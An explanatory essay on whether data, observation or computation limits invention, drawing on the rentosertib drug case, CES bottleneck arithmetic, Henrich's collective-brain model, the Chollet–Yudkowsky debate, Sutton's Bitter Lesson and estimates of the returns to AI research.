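# Data, observation and computation as limits on invention

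## What it means for data or computation to limit invention

Economists, anthropologists and AI researchers disagree about what limits new ideas and technology. Some think invention is limited by how little contact we have with the world. In their view, people with different habits and beliefs notice different things, try them out and pass on what worked, and a machine that learns from human records has little else to go on. Others think the limit is too little thinking, and expect that a machine with enough computation could learn far more from the evidence people already have. The two groups use "data", "compute", "bottleneck" and "intelligence" to mean rather different things, and defining these words removes some of the disagreement.

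### Four inputs and one drug

Rentosertib is an experimental treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and leaves untreated patients a median of two to three years to live. Insilico Medicine, which uses AI to look for drugs, developed it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes the work, which used all the inputs at issue in the wider debate.

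Data here means existing records that a person or a program can learn from. The Insilico team began with molecular measurements of patients' tissue and the text of papers, clinical trial records and grant applications. Their software ranked possible drug targets, and the top one was TNIK, a protein nobody had studied as a target in this disease.

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system, or to run research experiments on a computer. The team's software generated molecules to fit a pocket in TNIK, whose shape other researchers had already published. It also simulated how scar-forming cells would behave without the gene for TNIK. The simulation used an existing dataset of single cells, so it could only draw out what the dataset already implied, without adding measurements as an experiment would.

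An observation is a measurement of the world that is not yet in any record. For example, the chemists made the most promising molecules and used an enzyme assay to measure how strongly each one blocked TNIK. Because the molecules were new, no archive could have contained these measurements.

Environmental feedback is the result of trying an idea in the world. The early molecules bound TNIK tightly, but they dissolved poorly and liver preparations cleared them too fast, so the team changed the design. Later feedback came from a safety trial in 78 healthy volunteers, then a 12-week trial in 71 patients. *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, a summary from Peking Union Medical College Hospital in Beijing, reports that lung capacity rose by an average of 98.4 ml in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 ml in patients on a placebo.

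The boundaries between these inputs are not fixed. Feedback is an observation that nobody can make until there is an idea to try, and any observation becomes data once someone records it. The 71-patient result, for example, is now part of the literature that the next drug-hunting program will read. The case also does not settle whether data or computation is the scarce input. Those who think it is data will point out that the software had nothing to work on without the patients' tissue and the published protein structures, while those who think it is computation will answer that anyone could have used those records, but it took a program to find a target in them that nobody had pursued.

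### Skill, ideas and technology

Whether an input limits invention also depends on what it is meant to produce, which could be a more skilled AI model, a new idea or a working technology. An AI model's skill is how well it performs a task, such as predicting the next word of a text or solving test problems. A new idea is a claim or design that nobody has had before, such as the claim that blocking the protein TNIK may slow lung scarring. A working technology does its job reliably outside the laboratory, for the people who need it.

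Rentosertib is an idea that may become a technology. Ren and colleagues took roughly 18 months to get from the target to a candidate molecule ready for further testing, where the review *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* puts the usual time at three to five years. According to the review, the gain in lung capacity also exceeded the roughly 80 ml that counts as clinically important. That is encouraging, but the trial divided its 71 patients among several doses and a placebo, so the average for the top dose rests on few people. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced only in September 2026 that the first patient had received a dose in its phase III trial, the large trial that normally comes before approval. The software shortened the search and design work, but not the time patients' lungs take to respond.

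The same gap could open on a much larger scale. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) allows that even AI systems better than people at everything might not speed up technology very much, because experiments, supply chains for special materials and regulation all take time. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model a similar distinction between "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, and "broad" ones, which raise economic output. They show that narrow capabilities can accelerate while broad ones do not. They admit that this separation is a strong simplification, since progress on narrow tasks may spill over. Still, we can't infer from compute raising test scores that it also yields cures, or from slow clinical trials that AI models have stopped improving.

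### A bottleneck in numbers

A bottleneck is an input so scarce that output grows little unless that input grows. Economists have a standard formula for this, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution production function. With compute (K) and data (D) as the inputs and Y as the output, and with equal weight on each input, it reads:

Y = (0.5 K^ρ + 0.5 D^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ (rho) determines how well one input can substitute for the other. Economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1−ρ). The scarcer input limits output when this elasticity is below 1.

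Suppose that compute, data and output all start at 1, and that compute then rises 100-fold while data stays at 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1. The compute term shrinks to 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005, the data term stays at 0.5, and output is 1/0.505, or about 2. Even infinite compute would only remove the remaining 0.005, so output can never exceed 2. At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes √(KD), and output rises 10-fold. If the two inputs are perfect substitutes, ρ is 1 and the formula is a plain average, so output rises about 50-fold.

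The table adds a case just below 1, and also shows what a further doubling of either input would then bring.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output after compute rises 100-fold | If data then doubles | If compute doubles instead | Ceiling with unlimited compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 3.92 | 1.99 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 9.7 | 7.2 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 14.1 | 14.1 | none |
| Perfect substitutes | 50.5 | 51 | 100.5 | none |

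In the top row, data is a bottleneck in the full sense because doubling it nearly doubles output, while another doubling of compute adds almost nothing. In the bottom row, adding compute raises output more than adding data does.

A 100-fold rise is plausible. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, a 100-fold rise would take just under four years, and at 2.5-fold a year it would take about five.

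The 0.83 row shows why evidence settles so little. It has a hard ceiling and the row below it has none, yet after a tenfold rise in compute the two formulas give 2.8 and 3.2, a difference that noisy real-world measurements could easily hide. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note that applies the same formula to AI research, points out that economists often estimate ρ in settings where the ratio of the inputs varied only about twofold, and that people then extrapolate the result over many factors of ten. The ceiling also depends on the weights, and in the top row it would be 10 if data carried a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.5. There is no agreed unit for "data" in invention as a whole, so the formula is better for stating the dispute precisely than for resolving it.

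Much of the dispute is about which row applies in which field, and there is no reason to expect the same answer for chess, mathematics and lung disease. An estimate also applies only to the two inputs it compares. For instance, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour in AI companies, with results from about zero to 2.58. It does not estimate the elasticity between compute and data.

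### How AI training uses both

An AI model gains its skill through training. A program feeds the model examples, measures its errors, and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output, to reduce the errors. A language model takes in text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and learns to predict them. In the first and longest stage of training, developers run tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

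The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines training compute as all the arithmetic in a training run. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) uses a common approximation of six operations per parameter per token. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^24 operations.

Compute and data are less separate in practice than in the formula. A developer who finds ten times as much text needs ten times the compute to train the same model on it once. A developer with 100 times the compute and no new text must build a larger model or train on the old text again, and *Agentic Large Language Models* warns that repeated text may teach a model less than new text. Hao and Merrill call training "data-bound" when text is the limit and "compute-bound" when computation is. They derive an elasticity of about 0.76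 between model size and data from a well-known scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from those two quantities. An elasticity below 1 means that a shortage of either one can become a bottleneck.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a reward when the attempt is good, and changes so that good attempts become more likely. Often an automatic check supplies the reward, such as a test of whether code runs correctly. Developers now train all the major general-purpose models this way to improve their reasoning, according to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. Because the model learns from its own attempts, developers can use compute to produce something very like data, so the two are not fully separate inputs. The method works only where something can score the attempts. Chan and colleagues point out that mathematics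 and coding offer fast, reliable checks, while slower, noisier or more expensive feedback may limit progress in biology.

### Two senses of "compute-limited"

People who call AI "compute-limited" may mean either of two things, which point towards opposite forecasts. One is that more compute reliably brings more intelligence, so AI will keep improving as long as companies keep adding chips. This has some support, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes the past decade's advances largely to bigger training runs. The other is that a shortage of compute will slow AI research, however many clever researchers, human or artificial, work on it.

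The claims are compatible, since they mostly concern different uses of the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between training compute, used to build the model, experimental compute, used to try out new methods, and inference compute, used to run finished models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) likewise notes that compute has several roles in AI research, and that experimental compute could be the bottleneck. If every extra chip improves a company's models, its researchers might for that reason never have enough chips to test their ideas.

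The pessimistic sense comes up mostly in arguments about an intelligence explosion. The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the argument in 1965, in an essay on "the first ultraintelligent machine". He defined such a machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Good argued that because designing machines is one of these activities, an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines". He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an explosion, and that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

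Good's conclusion that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow holds only if better design is all that better machines require. Cunningham and colleagues reply that there may be no explosion if each improvement is harder to find than the one before, or if the process of machines designing better machines runs short of some other input. Good also inferred from the machine's skill that it could make all future inventions, as though skill alone were enough to produce ideas and working technologies.

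Recent authors define an intelligence explosion more loosely. Chan and colleagues define it as an acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. The version that receives most attention is the software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software with little or no new hardware. Developers can use better software almost at once, whereas new chip factories and data centres take years to build. But in this version, compute stays fixed while the labour of AI researchers grows. The same arithmetic as in the table above, where data stays fixed while compute grows, determines whether progress hits a ceiling.

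There are three views of what is scarce in invention. The first comes from the study of cultural evolution and treats a population as a "collective brain" whose members invent by learning from each other and recombining ideas. Michael Muthukrishna, one of its main proponents, says in LSE's *our collective genius and why we are all getting smarter* (2016) that for an innovator "it's better to be social rather than smart". Similar views appear in writing about AI. The title of Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI* continues "only new datasets", and the forum post *Limits to Learning* argues that data fundamentally limits any intelligence, natural or artificial. The second view is that computation sets the pace, because intelligence grows with calculation and enough calculation should make up for much of the missing data. The third is that AI has learned a great deal from records but must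 now learn by acting in the world and observing the results. Critics of this view reply that much of that practice can take place inside a computer.

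## The view that invention comes from populations

Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, set out the collective brain theory in detail and argue that inventions no more depend on heroic geniuses than a thought depends on one particular neuron. Schoolchildren, by contrast, learn that Gutenberg invented the printing press, Newton the calculus and Edison the light bulb. Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist, had worked out part of the theory's mathematics in 2004.

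The theory starts from individual brains. Human brains tripled in size over the last few million years, although brain tissue takes a lot of energy to run. Muthukrishna and Henrich propose that brains grew mainly to hold knowledge of how to live in a particular place, such as where to find water or how to make tools. People learn much of this from others, and they prefer to copy those who seem skilled, successful or respected. Nobody could now rediscover all this knowledge in one lifetime, and much of it works for people who don't know why it works. Muthukrishna and Henrich point to explorers who had brains as large as anyone's but could not survive in unfamiliar country because they lacked local knowledge.

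### Where new ideas come from

Muthukrishna and Henrich trace innovation to serendipity, incremental improvement and recombination. In an example of serendipity, Charles Goodyear discovered how to harden rubber when he accidentally brought some into contact with a hot stove. Similarly, microwave ovens originated when Percy Spencer noticed that a radar had melted the chocolate bar in his pocket. The accident with the stove gave Goodyear a new observation, but he could see that the rubber was better because he already knew, from the Roxbury India Rubber Company, what was wrong with ordinary rubber.

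Some famous inventions were incremental improvements on earlier work. At least 22 people had invented incandescent light bulbs before Edison and Joseph Swan modified them and sold them successfully. Gutenberg made some improvements to printing, but mostly popularised existing techniques.

Recombination means bringing together ideas that had been separate. The main evidence offered for this view is that several people often make the same discovery at about the same time, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus, and Scheele, Priestley and Lavoisier with oxygen. This would be a strange coincidence if discoveries depended on very rare minds, but we should expect it if they depend on which ideas are in circulation, because several people will have come across the same ones.

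Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace, who separately arrived at the theory of evolution by natural selection, best illustrate the ingredients. Both had read Thomas Malthus on population growth and Robert Chambers's *Vestiges of the Natural History of Creation*, and both had travelled among islands that differed a good deal from each other. In an article for the website Evonomics, Russell and Muthukrishna recount that the idea came to Wallace in 1858, when he was ill with fever in the Malay Archipelago. He remembered what Malthus had written about the checks that hold a population down, and realised that in every generation the fittest would survive those checks, so the species would improve.

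Darwin and Wallace both read Malthus's argument about human populations, but they had to visit islands to learn things that were not in his book. Neither experience was rare by itself, since many people read Malthus and many sailors visited islands. If this view of invention is right, a society that wants more discoveries needs more people who have seen unusual things, and better ways for ideas to reach them.

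The story also partly supports those who put thinking first. Wallace was in bed when the idea came to him, and he wasn't observing anything new. He had already done the reading and the travel, and he still had to connect them. Muthukrishna and Henrich raise a similar difficulty themselves, which is that millions of people lived in the same society but only two of them worked out natural selection. They answer that individuals do differ in ability, but that these differences are hard to separate from differences in the people and ideas each of them has met. They also admit that they rely on case studies, because nobody has analysed a random sample of innovations. This is a real weakness, since a list of simultaneous discoveries leaves out everything that only one person found.

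### What sets the pace

According to the theory, the rate of innovation depends on sociality, transmission fidelity and cultural variance. Sociality is how many people there are to learn from and how well connected they are. Transmission fidelity is how much knowledge survives when one person learns from another. Writing, printing, formal teaching and any change that makes a technique easier to remember all raise it. Cultural variance is how much people's beliefs, methods and skills differ. Most variations are worse than the usual way of doing things, but if people copy those who succeed, they will drop the failures and keep the rare improvement.

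Laws and customs can change all of these. Strict norms reduce variance by discouraging people from trying anything unusual. Muthukrishna and Henrich cite research linking forgiving bankruptcy laws and US food stamps to more people starting businesses, presumably because they lose less if they fail. Patents reward inventors but may also stop others from building on their work, so Muthukrishna and Henrich suspect patent protection is often too strong. Too much connection can also reduce variance, because if everyone can see the same few successes, everyone copies them. They think real societies are still a long way from that point.

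Muthukrishna and Henrich do not dismiss intelligence, but they think society produces much of it. Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, and researchers estimated that each extra year added 3.7 points to pupils' IQ. Average scores have also risen by about three points a decade since IQ tests began. Muthukrishna and Henrich take this to mean that people now have access to a larger stock of mental tools. They add that the correlation between IQ and creativity is only 0.20. However, that figure comes from comparisons between people, so it is weak evidence about minds that differ more than people do.

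Existing inventions also affect what people can think of next. Only people in Eurasia invented the wheel, and only they went on to invent pulleys and mills. According to the paper, the thermodynamics of a steam engine is much easier to understand when you have a steam engine. If so, some ideas are hard to think of until someone has built the thing that suggests them.

### Henrich's model

In *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, Henrich (2004) gave a formula for the link between population and skill. He wanted to explain how Tasmanians could have lost useful tools after rising seas cut them off from Australia, but the model applies to any skill that people learn mainly from each other.

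Take N people who make fishing nets, each with some level of skill. In every round, all the learners find the best net-maker and try to copy that person. Most end up worse than their model, and a few do better through luck or experiment. Henrich describes their results with a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail at the top. Its shape depends on two numbers:

- α (alpha) is the gap between the model's skill and the most common result among the copiers. It is large for skills that are hard to learn.
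- β (beta) measures how widely the copiers' results spread.

Because of the long upper tail, the average result is 0.577β better than the most common one, so the average copier falls short of the model by α − 0.577β.

That loss is only half of the calculation, because the learners copied the best person and not an average one. In a Gumbel distribution, the best of N people is expected to stand above the average by β ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. With 1,000 people ln N is 6.9, and with 4,000 it is 8.3. Average skill gains β ln N from the choice of model and loses α − 0.577β in the copying, so:

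Change in average skill = β ln N − (α − 0.577β) = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Henrich gets there from the Price equation, a general identity for evolving populations that splits any change into the effect of whom people copy and the effect of errors in copying. Skill holds steady when the two cancel out. Setting the change to zero and solving for N gives the critical population:

N* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

If α/β is 8, the critical number is e^7.423, or about 1,670 learners. If α/β is 10, it is about 12,400. Below the critical number, skill decays even though everyone copies the best person available. The table gives some worked cases.

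| α | β | Critical number of learners | Change per round with 4,000 learners | Change per round with 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 83 | +3.87 | +2.48 |
| 8 | 1 | 1,670 | +0.87 | −0.52 |
| 10 | 1 | 12,400 | −1.13 | −2.52 |
| 8 | 2 | 31 | +9.74 | +6.97 |

When a population falls from 4,000 learners to 1,000, the easy skill in the top row keeps improving, but more slowly, while the harder skill in the second row starts to decay. A shrinking group can therefore lose its most complicated techniques while still getting better at simple ones.

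In the bottom row, doubling the variation, β, cuts the critical population from 1,670 to 31. Doubling the population, N, adds only 0.69β to the change in each round, because the change depends on the logarithm of N. Variation helps this much because the next round of learners copies only the best result, so bad results do no lasting harm. The model leaves out the harm that bad results can do in real life, where a badly made canoe can drown someone.

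Individual ability can also matter more in the model than the theory's slogans suggest. If learners copied more accurately and α/β fell from 10 to 8, a group could keep the same skill with about a seventh of the people. Henrich assumes that all human groups have the same cognitive abilities, which is reasonable for his purpose, but we therefore can't conclude from his formula that better brains would make little difference.

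N is the number of people who learn from each other, which can be well below the total population. Henrich estimates that a society of 4,000 has about 800 learners for a craft that only one sex practises, after leaving out children and older people. Regular contact with neighbouring groups would raise this number. He also assumes that people rarely work out enough by themselves to surpass the person they copied. If they did so on average, skill would rise whatever the size of the group. If some learners copy their parents instead of the most skilled person, skill rises or falls more slowly, but the critical population stays the same.

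Learners must also be able to tell who is best. In an appendix, Henrich has them judge by results, such as the number of tapirs a hunter has killed, and finds that selection grows weaker when skill has less effect on the results. Environmental feedback enters the model through these results. The model has no separate term for new observations, which enter, if at all, among the lucky experiments that β covers. It also can't represent recombination, because skill is a single number.

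Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, tested how much Henrich's results depend on his assumptions. With a normal distribution in place of the Gumbel, a shrinking population still loses skill, though it has to shrink further for the same loss. The assumption that everyone copies the best person is a bigger problem for explaining gains, because if everyone copies at random the model predicts no accumulation at all. For losses the assumption is cautious, since people who chose their teachers badly would lose skill even sooner. Vaesen concludes that Henrich's results do not extend to gains. Henrich had not used the model to explain a particular gain, although he suggested that it might apply to periods of rapid progress. But the wider theory holds that larger and better-connected populations invent more, which is a claim about gains, and the formula supports it only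 as far as people are good at choosing whom to copy.

### The paradox of diversity

Henrich's formula also leaves out the trouble that very different people have in working together. Differences in what people believe, know and do supply the material for recombination, but they also make it harder for people to understand each other or agree on a goal. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* (Schimmelpfennig, Razek, Muthukrishna and colleagues, 2022) calls this the paradox of diversity. The paper uses "diversity" to mean these differences, which may or may not go with differences in ancestry.

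Some of this diversity is unavoidable, because nobody has time to learn everything. Students who stop short of a PhD typically learn no mathematics developed after 1900. The paper models the resulting division of labour as a group of N people facing M fields of knowledge, each person with a brain of capacity b. A specialist reaches a skill of b in one field, while someone who studies every field reaches only b/M in each. With a capacity of 12 and four fields, a person can reach 12 in one field or 3 in all four. Two people are directly connected only if they share a field, and the paper measures coordination by how easily one can get from any person to any other through these connections. When people study more fields, coordination improves but skill falls. A larger population has more knowledge but coordinates less well.

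A large population can still support narrower specialists. A small town may have one doctor who treats everything, while a doctor in New York can concentrate on a small part of the kidney because other doctors treat the rest of the body. The paper notes that New York would not last long if everyone there were a kidney specialist.

Studies of real teams give mixed results. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which teams were more creative when their members differed in personality, values and attitudes, while differences in nationality, race or ethnicity had no effect or a negative one. In a geopolitical forecasting contest, diversity helped larger teams and hurt smaller ones. The studies define diversity differently and follow it over different periods, so it's hard to infer an ideal amount of diversity from them.

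There may be no single ideal amount. The authors argue that a society which tolerates practices that do badly today will adapt better if conditions change. They cite research on firms in 18 industries, which found that companies with strong, uniform cultures did worse than more flexible ones in volatile times. Much also depends on how a society handles disagreement. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) argue in *What makes us smart* that political, legal and scientific institutions can turn "mindless mobs into wise crowds" by encouraging some ways of deciding what is true and suppressing others.

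### Chollet and Yudkowsky on brains and civilisation

Muthukrishna and Henrich tried to explain differences within and between human societies. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras software library, applied a similar view to machines in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has long argued that AI could improve very rapidly, answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

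In the passages that Yudkowsky quotes, Chollet says that "our environment, not our brain" is the bottleneck to our intelligence. He argues that a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read and would have met few intellectual challenges. Children who grow up outside human society do not develop language. Even today, people with exceptionally high IQs do not have proportionally exceptional power over their circumstances. Chollet concludes that most human intelligence is in our civilisation, in its books, computers and science, and that a superhuman brain would run into the same limits as ours. No single human can build an AI that surpasses humans, so he expects no single AI to build one that surpasses itself. In an AI Podcast interview, *What is Intelligence?*, he similarly described intelligence as "externalized" in the internet and in other people.

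Chollet also denied that general intelligence exists. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats random guessing across all possible problems. Yudkowsky accepts the theorem but considers it irrelevant, because it gives equal weight to every conceivable problem, including those without any pattern, while the real world is full of patterns.

Yudkowsky explains this with coin tosses. If every sequence of heads and tails were equally likely, a thousand heads in a row wouldn't help us predict the next toss. In a more orderly world we can do better with Laplace's rule of succession. Under this rule, the chance of another head after h heads and t tails is (h + 1)/(h + t + 2), which is 1,001/1,002 after a thousand straight heads. The rule works for a coin with any bias, but it can't detect a repeating pattern such as head, tail, tail, which a person would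 notice. Yudkowsky also points out that humans can walk on the Moon and octopuses can't. So some methods are more general than others in any world like ours, even though none is best in all conceivable worlds.

This seems to me a sufficient answer to the theorem, but it does not settle how much experience a general learner needs. Yudkowsky agrees that it needs some, but he objects that Chollet gives no argument for the further claim that it needs so much that everything slows down. That objection is fair, but it does not show that the amount is small.

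Chollet also objected that people who expect an intelligence explosion locate intelligence in individual brains. Yudkowsky replies that it doesn't matter whether the intelligence is individual, because a hundred agents who pursue a goal coherently affect everyone else just as one agent would. A collective brain could then undergo the explosion itself. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues would presumably ask how the hundred agents stay coherent, and Yudkowsky himself thinks that humans are bad at it. He cites a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who coordinated their moves in an online forum, led by four chess masters. He blames the slowness of human speech, which machines would not share. However, chess is a poor test of the collective brain theory, because all the players saw the same board and so had no different observations to pool.

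Yudkowsky responds to the claim that intelligence is stored in civilisation by arguing that civilisation taught itself, since "we didn't learn from aliens". He compares this to AlphaGo Zero, which became better than any human at the board game Go by playing against itself, and he sees no reason why a machine could not overtake human reasoning and science in a similar way. This shows that no outside teacher is necessary. But people taught themselves by trying things on real animals, metals and diseases, whereas a Go program starts with the complete rules of its world. The dispute is over whether a computer could repeat the process without much contact with the world.

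Yudkowsky's objection to the argument from high IQ is stronger. All humans have nearly the same brain, so the small differences between us are weak evidence of what a much larger or faster one could do. He says Chollet's reasoning would also let us look at the cleverest chimpanzees, see that they build no rockets, and conclude that no human will reach the Moon. Those who favour the collective brain can answer that the difference between us and chimpanzees is largely accumulated culture. *Limits to Learning* makes this argument, building on Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*. But chimpanzees can't accumulate culture as we do, and Muthukrishna and Henrich themselves attribute this partly to our large brains.

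Chollet's most specific claim is that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky asks us to imagine AI researchers who think 1,000 times faster inside a computer, where they can run programs but can't do new experiments in physics or biology. He guesses that AI progress might speed up 50-fold rather than 1,000-fold, because the researchers would have to wait for their computers. Even if that guess is wrong, it is hard to believe that such researchers would make no difference, though the example covers only AI software.

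The two also disagree about the past. Chollet says that civilisation has long been improving itself, yet science has advanced only linearly, with no more progress in physics between 1950 and 2000 than in the half-century before. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent science, which he blames on bureaucracy, but points out that the world economy has grown exponentially. The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, takes a position in between. He agrees with Chollet that intelligence alone has rarely made individuals influential, but thinks that science has been accelerating, because scientists use its results to build better tools. He also suggests that simulating average people, in greater numbers and at a higher speed, would make discovery faster. Computation could then make up for a shortage of people. In Henrich's formula, the simulated people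 would add to N, but they would raise β only if they differed from each other.

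## The view that computation sets the pace

Barak's simulated people would turn computation into research. Many AI researchers think computation has driven their field for decades in a simpler way, because the methods that could use more of it kept outperforming the others. Others consider computation just as important but expect it to limit AI progress, since researchers need chips to test new ideas.

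### Seventy years of AI research

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, made the best-known case that computation drives progress. The essay starts from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially. A research project lasts only a few years, so researchers tend to treat the speed of their computers as fixed and improve their programs by writing in what they know about the problem. This helps at first, but computers soon become much faster, and general methods that can use the extra speed overtake the hand-built ones.

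The program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to use human understanding of the game, and they objected that people did not play by brute force. Computer Go followed the same course 20 years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In the 1970s, some entrants to a US government competition in speech recognition built knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract into their programs. They lost to entrants using statistical methods that did far more calculation. Vision researchers once designed programs to look for edges and simple shapes, but have since replaced nearly all of those methods with neural networks.

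Sutton concludes that search and learning are the two methods that seem to improve without limit as computation grows. He wants AI systems that can "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". His examples are all famous successes, and he does not count the cases where built-in knowledge kept its advantage. More importantly here, he compares computation with knowledge that researchers put in by hand, not with data. He credits modern speech recognition partly to "huge training sets". Chess and Go programs can produce their own games from the rules, but a speech program needs recordings of people talking, so one can accept the bitter lesson and still think that data is the bottleneck.

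The argument also depends on computation continuing to grow, as it has so far. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The amount of new AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown more slowly, by about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of roughly sixfold in 2023. If training runs keep growing faster than the supply of chips, each one will take up a larger share of the world's chips, so the fivefold pace can't last indefinitely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on preparing society for very fast technological change, estimates that the largest runs can grow another 10,000-fold before they hit limits such as the supply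 of electricity.

### Brains and networks on one scale

According to a bolder version of the argument from 2022, the capability of any reasonably efficient learner, whether an animal brain or an artificial network, depends on its total training computation. This is the computation it does at each step multiplied by the number of steps. For example, a honey bee has about a billion connections between neurons. If each can act 100 times a second, and the bee matures in about a million seconds, its brain does about 10^17 operations while it learns. The same method gives about 10^25 for a person by the age of 30.

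| Learner | Training computation (operations) | Training data (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Honey bee | 10^17 | 10^12 |
| AlphaGo, a Go program | 5 × 10^20 | 2 × 10^11 |
| Cat | 2 × 10^21 | 10^13 |
| Raven | 2 × 10^22 | 10^14 |
| GPT-3, a language model from 2020 | 3 × 10^23 | 5 × 10^12 |
| Human | 10^25 | 10^16 |

Ranking these learners by general ability would probably give a similar order. From the trend in training compute, the model predicted AI as capable as a person between 2026 and 2032. That forecast has held up fairly well. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, or 50 times the human figure. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems now sometimes beat human experts at AI research, though GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete. An error of a factor of 100 matters little on a scale that runs from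 bees to people, but it shifts the forecast by almost three years if training compute grows fivefold a year.

The right-hand column is a bigger problem for the view that computation alone sets the pace. Data rises along with computation between the bee and the human, so we can't tell from comparing the brains which of the two produced the ability. Computation with nothing to learn from certainly doesn't produce it. Computers that mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum between 2018 and 2022 learned nothing, even though they did the equivalent of about 5 × 10^28 operations, thousands of times the human figure.

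The model also depends on culture to explain why only humans have complex technology, since elephants and some whales have very large brains too. In the model, language lets each person learn from a compressed record of what earlier people experienced. Muthukrishna and Henrich would agree, and on this account data from other people is part of what sets humans apart.

### How inefficiently machines learn

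If AI has already used more computation than a brain and still does some things worse, its algorithms must waste much of that computation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that language models learn "very roughly 100,000 times less efficiently" than humans. It assumes that everything a person learns by adulthood takes 10^24 operations, a tenth of the figure in the table, and that a future GPT-6 would take 10^29 operations to train and would be as capable as a person. Dividing the second number by the first gives 100,000.

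The number is therefore a guess about a model that did not yet exist. If Grok 4 already matched a person, the same division would give only 500. The comparison also leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain before it learned anything.

The authors infer that AI software has much room to improve. A 100,000-fold gain would be about 17 doublings. If progress were equally likely to stop at any of them, we should expect about eight, which would still make training some 300 times more efficient. They think the true limit lies far beyond the brain, because brains can't use some of the algorithms that computers can, and because people see too little of the world to make full use of their brains. If the rules for training AI efficiently also apply to brains, a human brain should learn from about 10,000 times more data than a person encounters in a lifetime.

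That last step is a problem for the view that only computation matters, because it implies that a machine with the computing power of a brain could do much better than a person only if it had thousands of lifetimes' worth of experience. The estimate of 100,000 refers to operations, and a program that needs fewer operations may need just as much data.

### When AI research would speed itself up

AI systems could find these better algorithms themselves, and the number at work would depend on compute. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day, while AI models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks that ran for up to eight hours. If expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's, dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies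 employ.

Even so large a workforce might produce only a burst of progress that soon fades. Economists summarise the question in a number called the returns to research effort, or r. If A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour, Chan and colleagues write the speed of improvement as:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ (lambda) measures how much extra progress comes from extra labour, and β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as software improves. Once AI does all the research, better software has the same effect as more researchers, so research effort (E) grows in proportion to the level of software (A). The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises over time only if λ is larger than β. The condition for a software intelligence explosion is therefore that the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, are above 1. If r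 is below 1, each doubling of software quality takes longer than the last.

Chan and colleagues report central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI. Averaged across the fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. At those averages, each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, the second would take 3.4 and the third 2.6, and after about 17 months AI would be improving ten times as fast as it is today.

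An average λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their progress, whereas economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work. With λ at 1 and r unchanged, the same speed-up would take about 23 months. That is still very fast, so the conclusion depends much more on r than on λ.

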